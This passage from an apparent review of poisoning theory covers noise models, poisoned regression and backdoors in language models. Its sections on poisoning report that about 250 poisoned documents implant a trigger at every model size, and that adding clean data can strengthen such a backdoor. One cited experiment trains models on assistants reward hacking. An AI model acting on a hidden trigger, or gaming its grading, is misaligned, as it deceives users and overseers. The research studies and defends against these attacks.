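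On 14 standard tabular datasets the advantage disappears. The average scores are 0.79 for Deep Isolation Forest, an existing outlier detector, 0.77 for SlicedWF, 0.76 for SinkWF and 0.73 for the variance-based filter. SinkWF does well on several datasets where outliers are common, but it scores only 0.58 on a dataset of 95,156 points with 0.03% outliers, where Deep Isolation Forest scores 0.93. Outliers this rare hardly change the distribution, and removing an equally small group of clean points can change it just as much.

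Xu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on 70,000 handwritten digits after masking part of some images. The next table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and clean images, where lower is better.

| Corruption | No filtering | SlicedWF | SinkWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter masked in 5% of images | 17.2 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| A quarter masked in 15% of images | 21.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
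| Top half masked in 5% of images | 12.1 | 20.8 | 9.0 |
| Top half masked in 15% of images | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Filtering improves the score three- to fourfold at 15% corruption, but at 5% SlicedWF makes it worse. This is odd because SlicedWF separated masked from clean images almost perfectly in all four cases, so the generator presumably trained on nearly clean digits each time. A generator trained on the full, uncorrupted dataset scored 12.5, which is worse than the 4.8 after filtering a corrupted one. Much of the variation must therefore come from differences in training unrelated to outliers, and the paper lists single scores without error bars. The experiment shows that the method can find masked digits, but not how much this improves the generator.

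## How far does the theory apply to poisoned training data?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. An algorithm picks the rule by fitting labelled training examples. The theory applies directly to an adversary who corrupts some of these examples. The clean distribution is now over pairs of an input and its correct label, and the analyst wants to find the correct rule. The loss is the chosen rule's error, the probability that it mislabels a fresh clean input.

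### Malicious and nasty noise

Valiant proposed *malicious noise* in 1985. Each training example independently comes under the adversary's control with probability ε, and the adversary may replace it with any input and label. Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which fraction ε of the examples to replace. Blanc and Valiant point out that nasty noise is the same as adaptive replacement of samples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reserves the word "poisoning" for adversaries who can choose their targets, which the malicious adversary cannot do.

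Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, showed how little malicious noise a learner can tolerate. Their argument needs only two possible rules that agree on one input, u, and disagree on another, v. Let v have clean probability p. Genuine examples of v then make up a share (1 − ε)p of the training data, and the adversary can add examples of v with the wrong label up to a share ε. If p = ε/(1 − ε), the two shares are equal, and half the labels at v are "yes" and half "no" whichever rule is correct. Any fixed answer at v is wrong in one of the two cases, so no learner can guarantee an error below

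ε/(1 − ε)

which is 0.053 at ε = 0.05. To guarantee an error below 1%, the corrupted share must stay below 0.99%.

A nasty adversary can relabel half of the genuine examples of v without adding any, which uses a budget of only p/2. With budget ε it can therefore hide a disagreement of probability p = 2ε, so the smallest error a learner can guarantee is 2ε, or 0.10 at ε = 0.05. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, credit this limit to a 2002 paper by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. The two limits are the distances at which a Huber adversary and a total variation adversary can make two clean distributions indistinguishable. They apply to learners that give each input a fixed label. In both examples, a learner that labels v by a fair coin toss each time halves the worst-case error.

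With unlimited data and computing time, a learner can attain both limits by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The class of rules must have a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, which make up a fraction ε, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most ε. Under malicious noise, the other 1 − ε of the examples are a fair sample of clean data, and the chosen rule is wrong on at most ε/(1 − ε) of them. Under nasty noise, the rule may also be wrong on every clean example that the adversary removed, which adds another ε, for a total of 2ε.

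Searching a large class takes too long in practice. Kearns and Li showed how to convert any fast learner that needs s clean examples into one that withstands malicious noise at a rate of about log(s)/s, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). For s = 1,000, this rate is about 0.7%, and about one in a thousand random batches of 1,000 examples is entirely clean. The converted learner therefore trains on many batches and keeps the rule that does best on further data.

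For fast algorithms, the difference between the two adversaries depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one known distribution. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that if a class of rules has a fast learner that withstands malicious noise for every distribution, it also has one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate. The error limit unavoidably rises from ε/(1 − ε) to about 2ε. If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the tolerable noise rates can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes are easy to learn at one rate of malicious noise, yet no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when the rate of nasty noise is a hundred times lower. For algorithms that ignore pairs of examples with the same input but opposite labels, the tolerable rates differ by at most a factor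 of two.

Random mistakes are much easier to handle than deliberate ones. If each label is flipped at random with probability 0.4, the majority label at each input is still correct, and a learner can make its error arbitrarily small with enough data.

### Regression at the average point and at the worst point

When the rule predicts a number instead of a label, the damage depends heavily on where the analyst measures it. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, study an adversary who knows the true curve, the data and the estimator, and may change a fraction ε of the n responses to any value. The d predictors stay intact, and the true curve has a bounded slope. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax errors are of order

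average squared error: ε^((d+2)/(d+1)) + n^(−2/(d+2))

largest error at any point: ε^(1/(d+1)) + n^(−1/(d+2))

The table gives the corruption terms, with the average squared error converted to a root-mean-square error.

| Corrupted share ε | Average, one predictor | Worst point, one predictor | Average, five predictors | Worst point, five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
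| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

With one predictor and 10,000 examples, sampling error is about 0.05 for both the average loss and the worst-point loss. The error from corruption exceeds this at about 170 bad responses for the average loss, but at about 22 for the worst-point loss.

These orders come from an adversary hiding a bump in the curve, as it does when the target is a density at one point. Two curves with bounded slope can differ by a bump of width h and height about h, which covers a share h^d of the inputs. Noise hides most of the difference in the responses there, so the adversary needs to change only about a fraction h of them. That is about h^(d+1) of all the data, so an adversary who can change a fraction ε can hide a bump of height about ε^(1/(d+1)). For one predictor and ε = 0.01, the bump covers 10% of the inputs and is 0.1 high.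 If the adversary had to spread its bad responses evenly, they would make up 1% of every neighbourhood, and the error would be about 0.01 everywhere.

Zhao and Wan begin with an estimator that takes a robust average of the responses near each point. It fails wherever more than half of the nearby responses are corrupt. In their example with 10,000 points on a sine curve, 250 bad responses around each of two points did little damage, but 1,000 around each produced tall spikes in the estimate. They remove the spikes by replacing the estimated curve with the closest one whose slope stays within the assumed bound. The corrected estimator attains the optimal order for both losses, up to logarithmic factors, but requires a lot of computation when there are many predictors.

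The worst-point guarantee also requires clean inputs to be reasonably dense everywhere. If the density can approach zero, the adversary can concentrate on a region with little clean data, and the guarantee becomes trivial. Attacks on large models often target such regions.

### A near-constant number of documents

A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using a short phrase as the trigger to make models produce gibberish. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so the larger models saw far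 more clean text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger increased perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a model's text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text, and all the models with 250 poisoned documents ended above 200. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text did not change the result.

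The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack barely changed. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results for one model gives about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate with the smaller dataset and 34 with the larger. They warn that the form of such a formula depends heavily on which functions the fitting program may use.

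A theory that sets the adversary's budget as a fraction of the data seems to predict instead that an attacker would need 22 times as many documents to do the same damage to the largest corpus in the table as to the smallest. The poisoned share falls by a factor of 22 between the two, and an error limit of order ε falls with it.

These experiments test narrow behaviours, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors. In two separate tests, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers cut the success rate to nearly zero in one model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in another. The study shows how little poison can implant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would survive the full training of a commercial model.

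### Average error and targeted error

The fraction-based limits and the near-constant count are compatible because they concern different errors. A limit of 2ε applies to the average over clean inputs, so the error on a group of inputs with clean probability p can be as high as 2ε/p. With ε = 0.001, a group that makes up 10% of the inputs has an error of at most 2%, while a group that makes up 0.1% has no protection. A trigger phrase that ordinary users never type has a clean probability of almost zero, so a model can fail every time the phrase appears and still have a negligible average error.

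A two-feature example shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter while their share does not. Suppose the second feature x₂ is zero for every clean input, and the correct label is "yes" when the first feature x₁, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive. The learner may use any rule of the form

"yes" if x₁ + b·x₂ > 0

and chooses b to fit the training data. Clean examples leave b undetermined. A single poisoned example with features (1, 10) and the label "no" forces b to −0.1 or below. The rule then answers "no" to every input with x₂ = 10, and it still labels every clean input correctly. One bad example does this among a million clean ones just as it does among ten.

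Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this idea into a general condition. The *memorisation capacity* of a class of rules is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which its rules can give any labels while staying correct on clean data. If the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, an attacker can plant a backdoor with a number of poisoned examples of order

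(V + log(1/τ))/a

where V is the VC dimension, a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and τ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind exists.

This only partly supports the explanation. The theorem explains why the amount of clean data does not matter, but V generally grows with the size of the model, and the number of poisoned documents that sufficed in the pretraining experiments did not. For a network with billions of parameters, V can be in the billions, so the formula gives a sufficient number far above 250. The theorem also assumes that the learner fits every training example, which language model pretraining does not do.

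### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which an attack becomes much stronger when the analyst adds clean examples and the attacker's bad examples stay the same. Because the poisoned share falls, one would expect the attack to weaken or, judging by the pretraining experiments, to stay about as strong.

In one experiment, a language model with instructions to answer in German wrote lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned examples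 alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

In one of the other three experiments, models trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were the 19th century. In another, the training data showed an assistant *reward hacking*, or gaming the grading of a task, under a system prompt that requested it. In the third, a small image classifier learned from digits with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The table gives the share of responses that showed the behaviour when the trigger was present.

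| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit 5, 6, 8 or 9 labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the rates stayed low in every case. The misalignment result is the weakest because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. It is also the only result for which the total number of examples was fixed, so the stronger effect came from fewer poisoned examples.

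Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the learner cannot tell which of them goes with the behaviour. A penalty on large changes leads it to attribute the behaviour to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversations. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule this out, and the learner attributes the behaviour to the trigger instead. With k poisoned and m clean examples, the share of the behaviour that transfers to triggered conversations is

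1/(1 + c/k + c/(a + qm))

where q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and a and c are the strengths of the penalty on the task and on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. For k = 5,000 and q = 1, the share is 0.03 without clean examples, 0.63 with 5,000 and 0.76 with 100,000. Raising k to 100,000 without any clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

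The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a fixed set of bad examples becomes less harmful as its share of the training data falls. The minimax bounds support this assumption only for the worst case of an average loss. They do not imply that every set of bad examples becomes less harmful, and they do not cover the error on triggered inputs. In the German experiment, the model's behaviour without the trigger was unaffected, as an average-error bound would suggest, but the targeted error rose from zero to 72%. An analyst who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore approve data that produce a backdoor when mixed with the rest.

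Dilution weakens some attacks. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to create a general backdoor. In another study they cite, a model almost entirely stopped picking up a hidden trait once a quarter of its training data came from a source without the trait. The content of the clean examples seems to matter as much as their number.

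The attack also needs a minimum number of bad examples. With 100,000 clean number lists, the model learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones. The language experiments cover two small models, and nearly all of them train only a small set of added weights. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, matters too. With plain gradient descent, the model never answered in German. The regression model does not account for this, nor for cases where 50,000 poisoned examples alone were enough.

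### Models that cannot hold a backdoor

For simple models, the bounds can rule out backdoors. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc, and the correct rule divides the disc along a line through its centre. Two such lines at an angle of φ degrees disagree on a share φ/180 of the disc. Under nasty noise with ε = 0.01, the best-fitting rule has an error of at most 0.02 with unlimited data, so the adversary can turn the line by at most 3.6 degrees. Any input more than 3.6 degrees from the true line keeps its correct label, whatever trigger the adversary chose. The two-feature example lacked this protection because its clean inputs did not vary in the second feature.

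Manoj and Blum prove the general version. Linear rules through the origin have zero memorisation capacity when clean inputs fill a convex region of the space, because any change to the rule also changes the labels of some clean inputs. More flexible rules can have positive capacity even when clean inputs cover the whole space, because they can give the wrong label at isolated points without any clean error. For example, if inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true rule switches labels twice and the learner's rule may switch up to 12 times, the capacity is at least five, half the difference in switches.

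A learner who knows which changes to an input could be triggers can also check for a backdoor by looking for a rule that labels every training example correctly under all of those changes. If the training data contain enough triggered examples with wrong labels, no rule in the class can do this, and the failure reveals the corruption. If the learner finds such a rule, the backdoor does not work on it. When Manoj and Blum tried this on images of handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, as the theory predicts. The guarantee requires clean data in proportion to the complexity of the problem and does not cover triggers outside the learner's list. The search may also be too slow for large models.
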